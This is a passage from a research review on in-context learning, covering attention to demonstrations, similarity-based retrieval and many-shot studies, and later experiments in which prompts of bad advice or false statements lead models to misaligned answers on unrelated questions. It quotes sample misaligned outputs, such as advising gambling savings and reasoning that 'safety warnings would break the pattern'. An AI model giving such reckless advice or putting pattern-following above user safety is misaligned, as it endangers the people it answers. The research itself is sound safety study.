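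On 12 classification tasks, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was 73.5% accurate without demonstrations and 78.6% with them. The correction gave 72.8% with only its fixed vector, which did not help on average. It gave 80.6% with only its input-dependent term and 80.7% with both. In this experiment, nearly all of the benefit came from adapting the correction to the input.

However, other ways of obtaining a fixed vector can work much better. Iterative Vectors, for example, repeatedly refines the activation changes that demonstrations cause. Woo and colleagues tested it against their own method on the same 12 tasks.

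| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-27b | Qwen3.5-0.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 73.5% | 82.2% | 61.0% |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 78.6% | 87.9% | 68.5% |
| Iterative Vectors | 72.6% | 86.3% | 70.1% |
| Full input-dependent correction | 80.7% | 87.3% | 70.4% |

In Gemma, Iterative Vectors recovered 4.1 of the 5.7 points gained from demonstrations. In the small Qwen model, it did better than the demonstrations. The failure of a fixed vector in Llama therefore does not show that demonstrations never leave a reusable summary. The vector may have failed because of the model, or because Woo and colleagues simply averaged the changes to get it.

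Classification also puts fixed vectors at a disadvantage. Suppose demonstrations raise the score of "positive" relative to "negative" by 2 points for every positive review and lower it by 2 points for every negative one. With equal numbers of each, the average change is zero, so a fixed correction based on the average does nothing, even though the demonstrations help with every review. But if demonstrations of reckless advice raise the score of a reckless answer by 2 points for every question, the average captures the whole effect.

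Fixed vectors can also fall short outside classification. Llama solved 51.4% of grade-school mathematics problems without demonstrations and 69.6% with about 1,000 tokens of them. It solved 70.4% with the input-dependent correction, but only 52.1% with In-Context Vectors, another fixed-vector method. Here too, the demonstrations' contribution seems to have depended on the problem being solved.

Neither result shows that the contribution fades as queries become less related. Woo and colleagues fitted each correction to one task and tested it only on other questions from that task. A correction can vary a great deal between film reviews and still be just as large for a question about boredom. A good test of relevance gating would use the same measurements to record how much the attention outputs change for questions at several topical distances from the demonstrations.

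### Attention weight and influence

Even a single head's direct effect depends on what the head passes on as well as where it attends, although many of these experiments treat attention to a demonstration as a sign that the demonstration matters. Let $a_j$ be the head's attention on token $j$, and let $c_j$ be how much that token's content would raise the score of one answer over another if the head gave it all its attention. The head's direct effect on the choice is the sum of $a_j c_j$ over all tokens.

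For example, a head might give 60% of its attention to punctuation in the demonstrations, with $c = 0.05$, and 4% to their labels, with $c = 2$. The punctuation then contributes 0.03 to the difference between the answers, and the labels contribute 0.08. The labels have more than twice the influence of the punctuation with a fifteenth of the attention. The demonstrations' total attention share, 64%, does not show how much each part contributes.

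He and Hu (2026), in *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, tested how far attention and behavior can diverge. They gave Llama 2 7B pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the demonstrations had correct or scrambled labels. They recorded each head's attention weights at the last token of each prompt and calculated the distance between the two sets of weights. This distance is zero if the head attends identically to both prompts, and it reaches its maximum of $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.414) if the head puts all its attention on one token in the first prompt and on a different token in the second.

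The researchers then fine-tuned the model with an extra loss term that rewarded a larger distance. Over 5,000 training steps, the average distance rose from 0.516 to 1.413, almost the maximum. The model's attention had become extremely sensitive to the demonstrations, but the model answered questions no more accurately with correct labels than with scrambled ones. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 37.1% early in training to 27.9%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

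Training made the attention sharper but directed it to the wrong tokens. A head's most attended token was a label 58% of the time before training and only 26% of the time afterwards, when it was usually punctuation or a word from the demonstration texts. The loss rewarded any difference between the two patterns, whether or not it was useful for the answer.

The result is only limited evidence against ordinary measurements of attention. Models that He and Hu fine-tuned without the extra term also gained almost nothing from correct labels on the same questions, so the test left little room to detect a loss. On an easier test with arbitrary labels, correct demonstrations beat swapped ones by 35 points in the model trained for attention, compared with 19 points after ordinary fine-tuning, so the model with more sensitive attention also used the demonstrations more. He and Hu still regard attention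 as a useful diagnostic in models that weren't trained to satisfy it. Their experiments used only one base model and mostly one training run per method.

A low attention share for the demonstrations during unrelated questions would therefore be some evidence of relevance gating, but not enough. A stronger test would cut the connections from the demonstrations, as Cho and colleagues did, during both related and unrelated questions. If the demonstrations have little influence on unrelated questions, the cut should change those answers very little.

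### Attention to format, position and quality

Attention also depends on formatting, not only on topic. Regular formatting was essential in Cho and colleagues' prompts. On one set of film reviews, accuracy fell from 91.60% to 50.98%, about the same as guessing, when the researchers removed the line breaks, the colons and the words "sentence" and "sentiment." The model apparently needed some regular marker to locate the parts of the prompt, but replacing each colon with "@" made almost no difference.

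Position also mattered. The model's summaries of two texts were more alike when the texts were close together in the prompt, even if their content differed. Cho and colleagues suggest this as a reason the last demonstrations often have the most influence. A demonstration just before the query could therefore receive more attention than it would for its subject alone.

Attention heads can even respond to a stated measure of quality. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, gave models eight earlier outputs for the same input, each followed by a numerical score, and asked for a better output. In five open models, attention to an output correlated with its score. The average correlation over all layers and heads ranged from 0.29 to 0.43, and the highest in any single layer was 0.71. Differences in topic could hardly explain this correlation, since all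 eight outputs responded to the same input.

Some of this correlation might come from position, because the prompts listed the outputs in ascending order of score, with the best ones always closest to the end. A separate control makes it unlikely that position explains the whole effect on behavior. On reading comprehension and mathematics tasks, the examples with higher scores also gained more in probability, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.74. When Kaneko and Baldwin shuffled the scores and left the examples as they were, these correlations fell to about zero, which shows that the models were responding to the scores.

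## How the benefit of examples changes with their similarity to the question

If attention favors demonstrations that resemble the query, similar demonstrations should improve accuracy more than dissimilar ones. Developers were testing this years before anyone described emergent misalignment, because choosing better demonstrations is an easy way to improve a model's answers. Most of their experiments measure accuracy, which only imperfectly reflects how strongly the demonstrations influenced the answers.

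### Choosing demonstrations by similarity

Suppose a bank has 10,000 past customer questions, each with a label for what the customer wanted, and uses a language model to label new ones. It can put some of the old questions in the prompt as demonstrations. With retrieval, it makes a separate choice for each query. *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (2021) proposed the basic method:

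1. A sentence encoder, a separate model that turns text into vectors, converts every question in the pool into a vector called an embedding.
2. The encoder does the same for the query.
3. A program scores each question in the pool by how close its embedding is to the query's.
4. The program places the $k$ questions with the highest scores, together with their answers, before the query.

The usual score is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

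$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles and have a cosine similarity of 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. BM25, an older method that needs no encoder, scores two texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight.

Both kinds of score come from outside the language model, so they may differ from the similarity that its attention heads compute. Han and colleagues found that general-purpose measures of meaning predicted a model's answers much worse than its best attention head did. If retrieved demonstrations fail to help, the encoder may have measured the wrong kind of similarity.

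### Gain, influence and harm

Demonstrations can change many of a model's answers without making them much more accurate. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with and without demonstrations. With them, 12 wrong answers become right, 10 right answers become wrong, and 5 wrong answers change to other wrong answers. Accuracy rises by only 2 percentage points, although the demonstrations changed 27 answers and made 10 of them worse.

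The relevance-gating hypothesis predicts that unrelated demonstrations will change few of a model's answers, for better or worse. A small gain in accuracy from such demonstrations fits this prediction, but it could also occur if the model attends to them closely and learns nothing useful. A drop in accuracy is more informative because it shows that the demonstrations influenced the model, whether by supplying misleading content or by drawing attention away from the query.

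### What similar demonstrations add

Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, divided the gain in accuracy from demonstrations into three parts, each from correcting a different kind of error. The label space gain comes from correcting answers outside the set of permitted labels, such as "neutral" when a review must be called "positive" or "negative." The label format gain comes from correcting permitted labels that are worded in a way the scoring program doesn't recognize. The discrimination gain comes from correcting labels that are recognizable but wrong.

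They calculated each part by tracking individual answers. If demonstrations moved 15 of 100 answers from outside the label set to the correct label, and moved one correct answer out of the set, label space would contribute 14 points. Discrimination is the number of answers that went from wrong to right minus the number that went from right to wrong, counting only questions that the model answered with a recognizable label both with and without demonstrations.

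Long and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, on nine classification data sets with five demonstrations per prompt. When they chose the demonstrations at random, most of the gain came from label space and format. The gain from discrimination, the ability to tell the classes apart, was unstable and was negative for at least one model on every data set. The random demonstrations changed many answers from wrong to right and a comparable number from right to wrong, so they had considerable influence but improved discrimination little.

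Retrieving the five most similar demonstrations instead raised discrimination substantially, but the share of answers with a recognizable label stayed about the same as with random ones. Similarity therefore matters for discrimination but not for producing recognizable labels. For most of the models, an instruction listing the permitted labels helped about as much as random demonstrations, which suggests that demonstrations help models produce recognizable labels in much the same way an instruction does.

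*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reported that models could keep up to 95% of the gain when the prompt contained only the inputs or only the labels, if the format was right. When Long and colleagues gave the demonstrations wrong labels, discrimination fell sharply but the gains from label space and format hardly changed, so the models could still recognize the task.

They also separated similarity from usefulness by choosing demonstrations only from incorrect classes, so that following any of them would produce an error, as in Cho and colleagues' test. Discrimination fell further when these demonstrations were the ones most similar to the query than when they were chosen at random. The models evidently followed similar examples more closely even when this made them less accurate.

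Influence rose with similarity while accuracy fell, which is better evidence for relevance gating than the usual finding that retrieving similar demonstrations helps. However, both sets of demonstrations came from the query's own task, so the experiment doesn't show how much influence remains when the subject changes altogether.

### Thousands of demonstrations

*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) examines prompts with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. The researchers used open models with 7 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 2 that other developers had adapted to prompts of 32,000 and 80,000 tokens. The five main data sets had between 6 and 151 labels. In one of them, Banking-77, the model sorts customers' questions to a bank into 77 types, such as a lost card or a pending payment.

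Going from 10 to 1,000 randomly chosen demonstrations raised the accuracy of the 80,000-token model by an average of 36.8 points. The researchers had restricted the models to valid labels, so the extra demonstrations must have helped mainly with choosing among those labels.

Retrieving similar examples was far better than choosing them at random when the prompt was short. On Banking-77, where retrieval helped most, its advantage fell from 51.5 points with one demonstration to 4.9 points with 1,500. A single random example has the right label about once in 77 tries, but 1,500 random examples include an average of 19 for each label, so some of them probably resemble the query. The model may be finding those similar examples itself, so the shrinking advantage doesn't show that similarity stops mattering in long prompts.

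In tests by Bertsch and colleagues, a modest number of examples similar to the query helped more than a much larger number of random ones. The original Llama 2, which had room for only about 100 Banking-77 examples, reached 93.2% accuracy when they were retrieved with BM25. The 80,000-token version had room for 1,750 but reached only 88.1% with random examples.

### Cutting attention between demonstrations

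The gains from longer prompts could also come from the model combining hundreds of examples into an increasingly refined rule, since each demonstration can attend to those before it. To test this, Bertsch and colleagues divided the demonstrations into blocks and restricted which other blocks each block could attend to, while still letting the query attend to all of them.

The table gives the results for the 80,000-token model on Banking-77, with 500 demonstrations in blocks of 50.

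| Blocks that each demonstration could attend to | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All earlier blocks and its own | 80.04% |
| Its own only | 18.72% |
| Its own and the previous one | 51.16% |
| Its own and the first | 62.15% |
| Its own, the first and the previous one | 75.12% |
| Its own, the first and the previous two | 77.51% |

With the last pattern, the model kept 97% of its original accuracy even though most demonstrations could no longer attend directly to most of the others. The first block serves as an attention sink, and much of the loss of accuracy in the second row probably comes from removing that sink and disturbing normal attention. The loss is therefore weak evidence of how much the demonstrations depend on one another's content.

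Bertsch and colleagues also varied the size of the blocks. With fewer than 10 examples per block, accuracy was close to zero, and adding more blocks didn't help. With larger blocks, adding more raised accuracy greatly, even though each demonstration still had the same limited context. The researchers concluded that long prompts help mainly because attention from the query can select relevant examples from a larger collection, which they call retrieval in context.

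The conclusion fits relevance gating well, but the experiment doesn't fully establish it. The query could still attend to all 500 demonstrations, so even with the cuts, an attention head at the query could have picked out a few similar ones or averaged over all of them to form a general summary. Information could also still travel between distant demonstrations in stages. If each block attends to the two before it, information can move two blocks per layer and cross all 10 blocks in five of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers.

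When the researchers grouped 1,169 demonstrations by label, accuracy on a data set with 151 labels fell by 25.7 points. This drop is hard to explain by selection alone, because the examples and their similarity to the query did not change. Demonstrations seem to help more when their neighbors have different labels, perhaps because the contrast affects how the model represents each one.

### The dispute over other tasks

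Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, objected that Bertsch and colleagues had tested their explanation only on classification, and that the comparison may have favored block attention by giving the model access to more demonstrations. The second objection doesn't apply to the table above, where the query could attend to the same 500 demonstrations in every row. It applies more to comparisons between one block and many, but in those the researchers deliberately varied the number of demonstrations.

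The first objection matters more. To test other tasks, Zou and colleagues removed either the 10% of demonstrations most similar to the query or the 10% least similar, using BM25. They then calculated the average of

$$\frac{\text{score without the least similar 10\%}}{\text{score without the most similar 10\%}}$$

over seven prompt lengths from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. If a model scored 78% without the least similar examples and 60% without the most similar, the ratio would be 1.3. A ratio of 1 means that it made no difference which group they removed.

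The ratio was well above 1 for classification tasks such as Banking-77 and close to 1 for mathematics, summarization and most of the symbolic puzzles. In the one puzzle with a high ratio, the model had to name the shape drawn by a piece of graphics code, which is much like classification. Removing similar examples could also remove the query's correct label from the prompt, so in another test the researchers replaced those examples with dissimilar ones that had the same labels. The effect was smaller, but still noticeably larger for classification than for the other tasks.

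They then looked more closely at two large models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B, on two classification tasks. As prompts grew longer, keeping only the 10% of demonstrations most similar to the question worked almost as well as keeping them all. Removing just that 10% lowered accuracy considerably at every length. This is stronger evidence than the block experiment that the models select relevant demonstrations, because a model relying on a general summary of the task should lose little accuracy when a tenth of the examples are removed.

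It also bears on the prediction that many slightly relevant demonstrations can have about as much influence as a few highly relevant ones. In these tests, many less similar examples didn't make up for the missing close ones. But the scores measure benefit, so the remaining examples may still have influenced the model by making it more likely to choose wrong labels.

A ratio near 1 can mean that every example contributes about equally or that none contributes much. To distinguish these cases, Zou and colleagues filled longer prompts either with new examples or with repeated copies of the examples in the shortest prompt. In Llama 3.1 70B, new examples worked better than copies for mathematics and summarization. The model therefore learned something from the additional examples on those tasks, even though their similarity to the query made little difference. On multiple-choice science questions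 with no worked explanations, copies worked as well as new examples.

The benefit was small where it didn't depend on similarity. On the tasks with high ratios, Llama 3.1 70B's average score rose from 38.8 to 73.1 as the demonstrations grew from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. On the other tasks, it rose only from 53.3 to 56.4. Bertsch and colleagues' explanation therefore seems right for classification, where additional examples help most, but incomplete for reasoning and summarization.

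### Similar examples, fixed examples and mixtures

In 2025 several groups looked for ways to use many demonstrations with less computation. Retrieval takes a lot of computation in long prompts because the model has to process a new set of demonstrations for every query. With a fixed set, the model can process the demonstrations once, store their keys and values, and reuse them.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches in *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention*. The model processes the demonstrations in blocks of 50, using the attention pattern that had worked best for Bertsch and colleagues, and stores the results. For each query, a program retrieves the most relevant 30% of the blocks. Across five classification data sets, Llama 3.1 8B was 90% accurate with this method and 91% accurate with all the demonstrations in the prompt, so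 the less relevant 70% added almost nothing to accuracy. The model was also 91% accurate with individually retrieved demonstrations.

Similarity was less helpful for grouping demonstrations. Randomly formed blocks gave an average accuracy of 82.7%, compared with 76.4% for blocks of similar examples. Swapping a tenth of the examples between the similar blocks raised their accuracy to 81.0%. Like the sorting experiment, this suggests that a model needs examples close to the query and some contrast among them.

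The study also compared prompting with fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B was 91% accurate with a pool of roughly 2,400 to 3,450 examples in its prompt, depending on the data set. After fine-tuning a low-rank adapter on the same pool, it was 83% accurate, although training went through the examples about 30 times. Fine-tuning reached 90% only with the full training sets of 5,000 to 20,000 examples. So demonstrations aren't always weaker than fine-tuning per example on related questions. If this also held for traits such as recklessness, a low dose would not explain a prompt's narrow effect well when both methods used the same number of examples. But a model usually has to overcome earlier training to act recklessly, and it doesn't have to do that to sort bank questions.

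Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, combined 20 demonstrations similar to the query with up to 180 random ones that stayed the same for every query. With two Gemini models, this worked about as well as choosing all the demonstrations by similarity, and sometimes better. On a question classification task, accuracy hardly changed after 50 demonstrations when they were chosen by similarity, but was still rising between 150 and 200 when they were chosen at random. As more demonstrations are chosen by similarity, the later ones are less similar to the query, so they eventually add little more than random ones would.

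A fixed set can also be better than random without resembling any particular query. In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the researchers first trained a few artificial prompt tokens on a task, using a small model. For each training example, they calculated the gradient, the direction in which that example would push the tokens. They then looked for a set $S$ of $n$ examples whose average gradient $g_i$ was as close as possible to the average $\bar{g}$ over all the examples:

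$$\min_{S} \left\lVert \bar{g} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} g_i \right\rVert.$$

The selected examples should therefore have roughly the same effect as the full collection. With 4 to 128 demonstrations on nine data sets, they beat random selection by about 4% on average in Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, and by around 2% in five commercial models. These results show that some examples help with a range of queries, as the summary account predicts. Because the competing methods also chose one set for a whole task, the results don't establish whether a good fixed set can replace retrieval.

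### When similar questions need different methods

Similarity can be a poor guide to choosing examples when the answer requires several steps of reasoning. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) ranked the training questions by cosine similarity to each query and compared the top $k$ with the bottom $k$ as demonstrations. They averaged the results over five models from the Llama and Qwen families. On Banking-77, where the demonstrations had no worked solutions, the most similar ones were consistently better. On geometry, number theory and questions about detective novels, where the demonstrations included worked solutions, the most similar ones did worse than the least similar or an unselected set.

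A demonstration that looks like the question can mislead a model if the two need different methods. One geometry problem describes a right triangle with shorter sides of 60 and 80, draws a line from the right angle perpendicular to the longest side, and asks for the length of one of the two parts. The solution uses the triangle's area or the fact that the smaller triangles have the same shape as the whole. A supposedly similar demonstration also involves right triangles and a missing length, but its triangles all have a 60-degree angle, so its solution only halves a length twice. Chung and colleagues report that a model given this demonstration tended to reuse its steps and reach the wrong answer.

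If that is typical, the result is compatible with relevance gating. A model that attends most to similar questions would also be more likely to copy an unsuitable method from them than from other questions. As with the misleading labels, similarity would increase the demonstrations' influence and reduce accuracy. But accuracy scores can't confirm this for the whole data set, because a model could also fail after ignoring the demonstrations. Even the least similar demonstrations came from the same task, so a geometry question was still paired with geometry problems.

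Demonstrations did help some models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Qwen3 14B's accuracy on geometry, for example, rose from 66.2% with 16 demonstrations to 73.1% with 128. Choosing similar questions didn't help, so the gain probably came from something that applied to many of the problems, such as general solution methods. Models without this kind of reasoning often became less accurate with more worked solutions.

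Even in classification, the nearest examples aren't always the most useful. Song, Li and Xu (2026), in *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, retrieved the 20 nearest examples for each query, then used a separate decision model, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of options, to judge whether each example would help classify the query. Keeping the eight examples rated most useful, instead of the eight nearest, raised accuracy by 3.3 points in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In a small Qwen model, the gain was 4.5 or 6.3 points, depending on which decision model was used.

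This is limited evidence against the benefit of similarity. All 20 candidates were already close to the query, so the experiment shows only that cosine similarity ranks examples poorly within that group. The decision models were also larger than the models they assisted, and they were given the query and each candidate's label. They may have inferred the query's answer and favored examples with the same label, which the smaller model then copied.

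*Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) shows more directly that an example can be on the right topic and still reveal little about the task. In one task, the model had to name the company associated with a person. Some demonstrations used people who uniquely identify a company, while others used people with a less exclusive connection to it. The subject and format were the same, but two Qwen models were more accurate with the identifying examples, and the gap generally widened as the number of demonstrations rose from two to eight.

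### When demonstrations do harm

Correct demonstrations can also reduce accuracy. Qiu, Peng and Yang (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, altered the questions in demonstrations and gave each altered question its correct answer, so every demonstration was still a valid example of the task. Accuracy on sentiment classification, logic and mathematics word problems could still fall substantially. It fell most in smaller models, on harder tasks, and when more of the demonstrations were altered. The altered demonstrations must have influenced the answers, because if the models had ignored them, accuracy would have fallen by no more than the originals had raised it.

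A drop in accuracy after replacing good demonstrations can mean that the new ones mislead the model, or only that the old ones no longer help it. *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) reports an example with robots that learn tasks from demonstrations in their context. On tasks that were new to the robot's control model, replacing the 20 demonstrations of the task with 20 of a different one lowered the success rate from 26.2% to 0.6%. The model clearly needed the right demonstrations, but measuring how much the wrong ones interfered would require a comparison with no demonstrations.

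If relevance gating is right, adding many unhelpful demonstrations should eventually lower accuracy by taking attention from the query. Zou and colleagues found large declines in some models. On the tasks where similarity made little difference, Mistral Large's score fell from 61.5 with 1,000 tokens of demonstrations to 16.7 with 128,000, while Qwen2 72B scored about 48 at both lengths. The researchers suspect that some models had too little training on long texts, which could cause a decline even if every demonstration were useful. Bertsch and colleagues used shorter prompts and classification tasks and found no significant loss from adding examples.

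### Measuring distance in smaller steps

The cleanest test of the prediction would gradually change the subject of the demonstrations while keeping the task, format, labels and number of examples the same. No published experiment appears to have done this with a large language model. Most studies compare only two conditions, such as similar and random examples.

Artificial data allow better control of distance. *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (2026) includes an experiment in which each example is a point on a line, so similarity is distance, and the same jagged curve determines the answers everywhere. The researchers gave TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from numerical examples in its context, either random examples or the nearest ones from a pool of 100,000. The table shows the excess error, which is the error beyond the lowest that any method could achieve.

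| Examples in context | Random | Nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.151 | 0.066 |
| 16 | 0.151 | 0.040 |
| 32 | 0.134 | 0.024 |
| 64 | 0.103 | 0.018 |

Retrieval's advantage was 0.085 with both four and 64 examples, but in Bertsch and colleagues' experiments it shrank as the prompt grew. The size of the pool probably explains much of the difference. If the points are spread evenly, the 64 nearest of 100,000 cover less than a thousandth of the line, so all of them are close to the query. A prompt with 1,500 examples from Banking-77 uses about 15% of the available data, so many of the retrieved examples are no closer to the query than random ones.

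However, a simple rule that averaged the nearest answers benefited from retrieval in much the same way as TabPFN. Nearby points are more informative about a jagged curve, whatever the prediction method. The experiment therefore shows how useful close examples can be, but not that attention reduces the influence of distant ones.

Bertsch and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of three levels of similarity in language models. Averaged over Banking-77 and the data set with 151 labels, the accuracy of the 80,000-token Llama 2 was 97.9% when the prompt contained the test questions themselves with their answers, 93.9% with similar examples chosen by BM25, and 88.7% with random examples. The number of demonstrations differed between these cases. A long random set also contains some close matches, so accuracy fell less than it would have with distant examples alone. Even the random examples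 were short requests of the same kind as the query, much closer to it than advice about savings is to a question about boredom.

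## Whether narrow examples change answers to unrelated questions

Studies of emergent misalignment test models on questions far from the subject of the demonstrations, which accuracy tests rarely do. Earlier research had shown that a prompt full of harmful examples can get a model to comply with harmful requests, but the emergent misalignment studies use harmless questions that call for ordinary answers.

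Betley and colleagues were the first to try this, but examples of insecure code in the prompt failed to change GPT-4o's answers to unrelated questions. They used up to 256 examples, according to Afonin and colleagues. Relevance gating predicts this result, since a question about boredom has little in common with a Python function. But the experiment used one model and one kind of example, and code differs from conversation in format as well as subject.

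### Bad advice and harmless falsehoods

Afonin and colleagues tried other kinds of examples on 11 newer models from the Gemini, Kimi, Grok and Qwen families. Each prompt was a single message containing 16 examples of bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, followed by one of 48 open-ended questions. Each example had the headings "Prompt" and "Response," as did the question, whose "Response" was blank for the model to fill in.

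The researchers left out questions on the same subject as the examples. They dropped four questions when the examples gave financial advice, including one about a Nigerian prince who needs money. They dropped seven for medical advice and only the two about scuba diving for sports advice. This screening was fairly loose, since they kept a question about repairing the roof of a three-story building with the sports examples, although both concern physical danger.

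The researchers also tested nine of the models with 16 false statements from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often answer wrongly. A typical one is that London gets much more rain than New York. They removed 20 questions whose false answers might be dangerous to believe.

| Model | Misaligned answers after bad advice | Misaligned answers after false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.4% | 24.2% |
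| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 15.9% |
| Grok 4 | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3 Max | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 0905 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct | 0% | 0% |

When the models were given no examples, the judge flagged only one answer across all of them, which suggested unfriendly but legal ways to keep a neighbor off a lawn. The examples therefore caused nearly all of the misalignment in the table. After only two examples, a false statement about bullfighters' red capes and another about how much of the brain people use, Gemini 3 Pro advised someone short of money to gamble their savings at a casino.

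Larger models were not safer. In nine comparisons within model families, the larger model had a clearly higher rate in five and a clearly lower rate in only one. This fits Chan and colleagues' finding that larger models depend less on resemblance when they generalize from context.

The kind of falsehood also mattered. Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers 32.6% of the time after examples with conspiracy theories, but only 3.1% of the time after examples with logical errors, such as the claim that not all positive numbers are positive. Neither set is closely related to the test questions, so topical distance probably doesn't explain the gap. Repeating conspiracy theories may reveal more about a person's character than repeating logical errors does. Afonin and colleagues treat the comparison as preliminary because the boundaries between the categories are fuzzy.

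### True answers among the false ones

Real prompts rarely contain only errors, so the researchers also mixed true answers with the false ones. Gemini 3 Pro's misalignment rate fell from 24.2% when all 16 examples were false to 7.9% with 12 false examples, 1.6% with eight or four, and 1.1% with two. With eight false examples, the other three models in this test had rates between 0.7% and 2.5%.

Eight false examples should have produced a rate of about 12% in Gemini 3 Pro if each had contributed equally. The true answers seem to have counteracted the false ones. Attention that selects by topic can't easily explain this, because true and false trivia are about equally unrelated to a question on another subject. Inference about the speaker's reliability explains it more naturally. If each false answer doubles the odds that the speaker is unreliable and each true one halves them, eight of each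 cancel out. But adding the true answers also halves the share of examples that are false, and a model whose rate rises steeply with that share could show a similar drop.

### Safety against following the pattern

Afonin and colleagues explain their results as a conflict between two tendencies models learn in training, to give safe answers and to continue patterns in their context. In their account, models give misaligned answers when the tendency to continue the pattern is stronger. They based this explanation partly on the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Of 264 pieces of reasoning that preceded misaligned answers, 67% mentioned harm, danger or recklessness. Gemini 3 Pro wrote "Providing safety warnings would break the pattern" before telling an untrained diver that nothing bad would happen. In another run, it described the same conflict but put safety first and listed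 the ways the diver could die.

The researchers then added an instruction at the start of the prompt to prioritize either safety or the context. In Gemini 3 Pro, the safety instruction lowered the misalignment rate after false statements from 24.2% to 1.2%, and the context instruction raised it to 41.2%. The instructions had less effect on Grok 4, whose rate fell from 7.7% to 4.1% with the safety instruction and hardly changed, at 7.3%, with the context instruction.

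These instructions would probably have similar effects under any explanation in which the model can recognize the pattern, so their effects support the conflict explanation but rule out few others. They do show that Gemini's behavior is easy to override. A model whose idea of what is harmful had changed would be less likely to return to safe answers after two words of instruction.

Written reasoning can also let examples affect answers to unrelated questions, even if a model attends to examples only when their topic matches the question. Once the model has written that the examples show a pattern of incorrect answers, later positions can attend to that description, which contains no financial or medical vocabulary, instead of the examples. But reasoning isn't necessary for the effect. With reasoning turned off, Gemini 3 Flash still gave misaligned answers 12.8% of the time after false statements,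 compared with 15.9% with reasoning, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### Insecure code again

Afonin and colleagues also tested insecure code and got the same result as Betley and colleagues. With 64 code examples, two Gemini 2.5 models and two Qwen models gave no misaligned answers. These models gave misaligned answers up to 17% of the time when the 64 examples contained bad advice instead.

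The researchers suspect a format mismatch, because the examples were mostly code and the test questions called for prose. When asked for help with a hangover, for example, Qwen3 Max began writing a web application in Python. Similarly, fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code had a larger effect when the test prompts resembled the coding context.

The examples clearly influenced that answer even though the question was on an unrelated subject, so it is poor evidence that attention acts as a gate. They changed the answer's format and left no advice for the judge to score as harmful. A misalignment rate of zero therefore doesn't mean that attention prevented the examples from having an effect.

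Format may not be the whole explanation either. A flaw in a program is weaker evidence of the writer's intentions than a recommendation to put a child's education fund into cryptocurrency, and fine-tuning on code usually took about a thousand examples or more to produce misalignment. A useful test would put insecure code in the prompt and then ask the general questions in a coding format. If the mismatch in format was preventing misalignment, the answers should then be misaligned.

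### The same advice in two forms

Liu and colleagues varied the format while keeping the subject and the harmful text fixed. They presented eight pieces of bad advice either as demonstrations or, word for word, as excerpts from documents for the model to consult. They repeated this with ten separate sets of financial advice and ten of sports advice, each followed by 64 questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

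They then selected unrelated questions much more strictly. Without looking at the answers, they removed every question connected with money, physical or operational risk, medicine, illegality or a person in acute difficulty. The remaining 35 questions covered subjects such as wishes, philosophy and creative writing.

| Questions | Financial demonstrations | Financial documents | Sports demonstrations | Sports documents |
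|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 | 30.6% | 0.6% | 32.3% | 0.8% |
| 35 strictly unrelated | 28.6% | 1.1% | 31.4% | 1.4% |

Compared with documents, demonstrations raised misalignment by 30.0 points for finance and 31.6 for sports, and removing questions on nearby topics barely reduced the rates. The figures imply a rate of about 33% on the 29 removed questions for both subjects, only slightly above the rate on the unrelated questions. This comparison comes closest to directly testing the prediction that traits spread less to more distant questions, and the decline is very small. The test is coarse because many of the removed questions were not about finance or sports either.

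Demonstrations led to more misalignment than documents on 21 of the 35 unrelated questions for finance and 22 for sports, so the result did not come from a few odd questions. When the researchers combined similar questions into 16 groups and gave each group equal weight, the gaps were still 27.9 and 27.0 points. The gap depended more on the choice of examples than on the choice of questions, ranging from 11 to 41 points across the ten sets of financial advice.

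The document condition also addresses a different objection, that any long stretch of unrelated text might disturb a model. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes such an effect in Qwen3 32B. Truthful questions and answers in the prompt made the model's later answers more honest, but random chat turns also improved honesty noticeably. The benefit came mainly from filling the context. With Gemini, documents filled the context with the same harmful advice, but the misalignment rate stayed near zero.

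### What makes a model continue the pattern

Demonstrations differ from documents in several ways, so Liu and colleagues changed the presentation in stages. The table shows results for one fixed set of eight financial answers, with 128 Gemini 3.1 Pro outputs per version.

| Presentation of the same advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations with an open response slot | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
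| Documents without a header | 0% |
| Questions and answers labeled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labeled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's responses | 3.9% |
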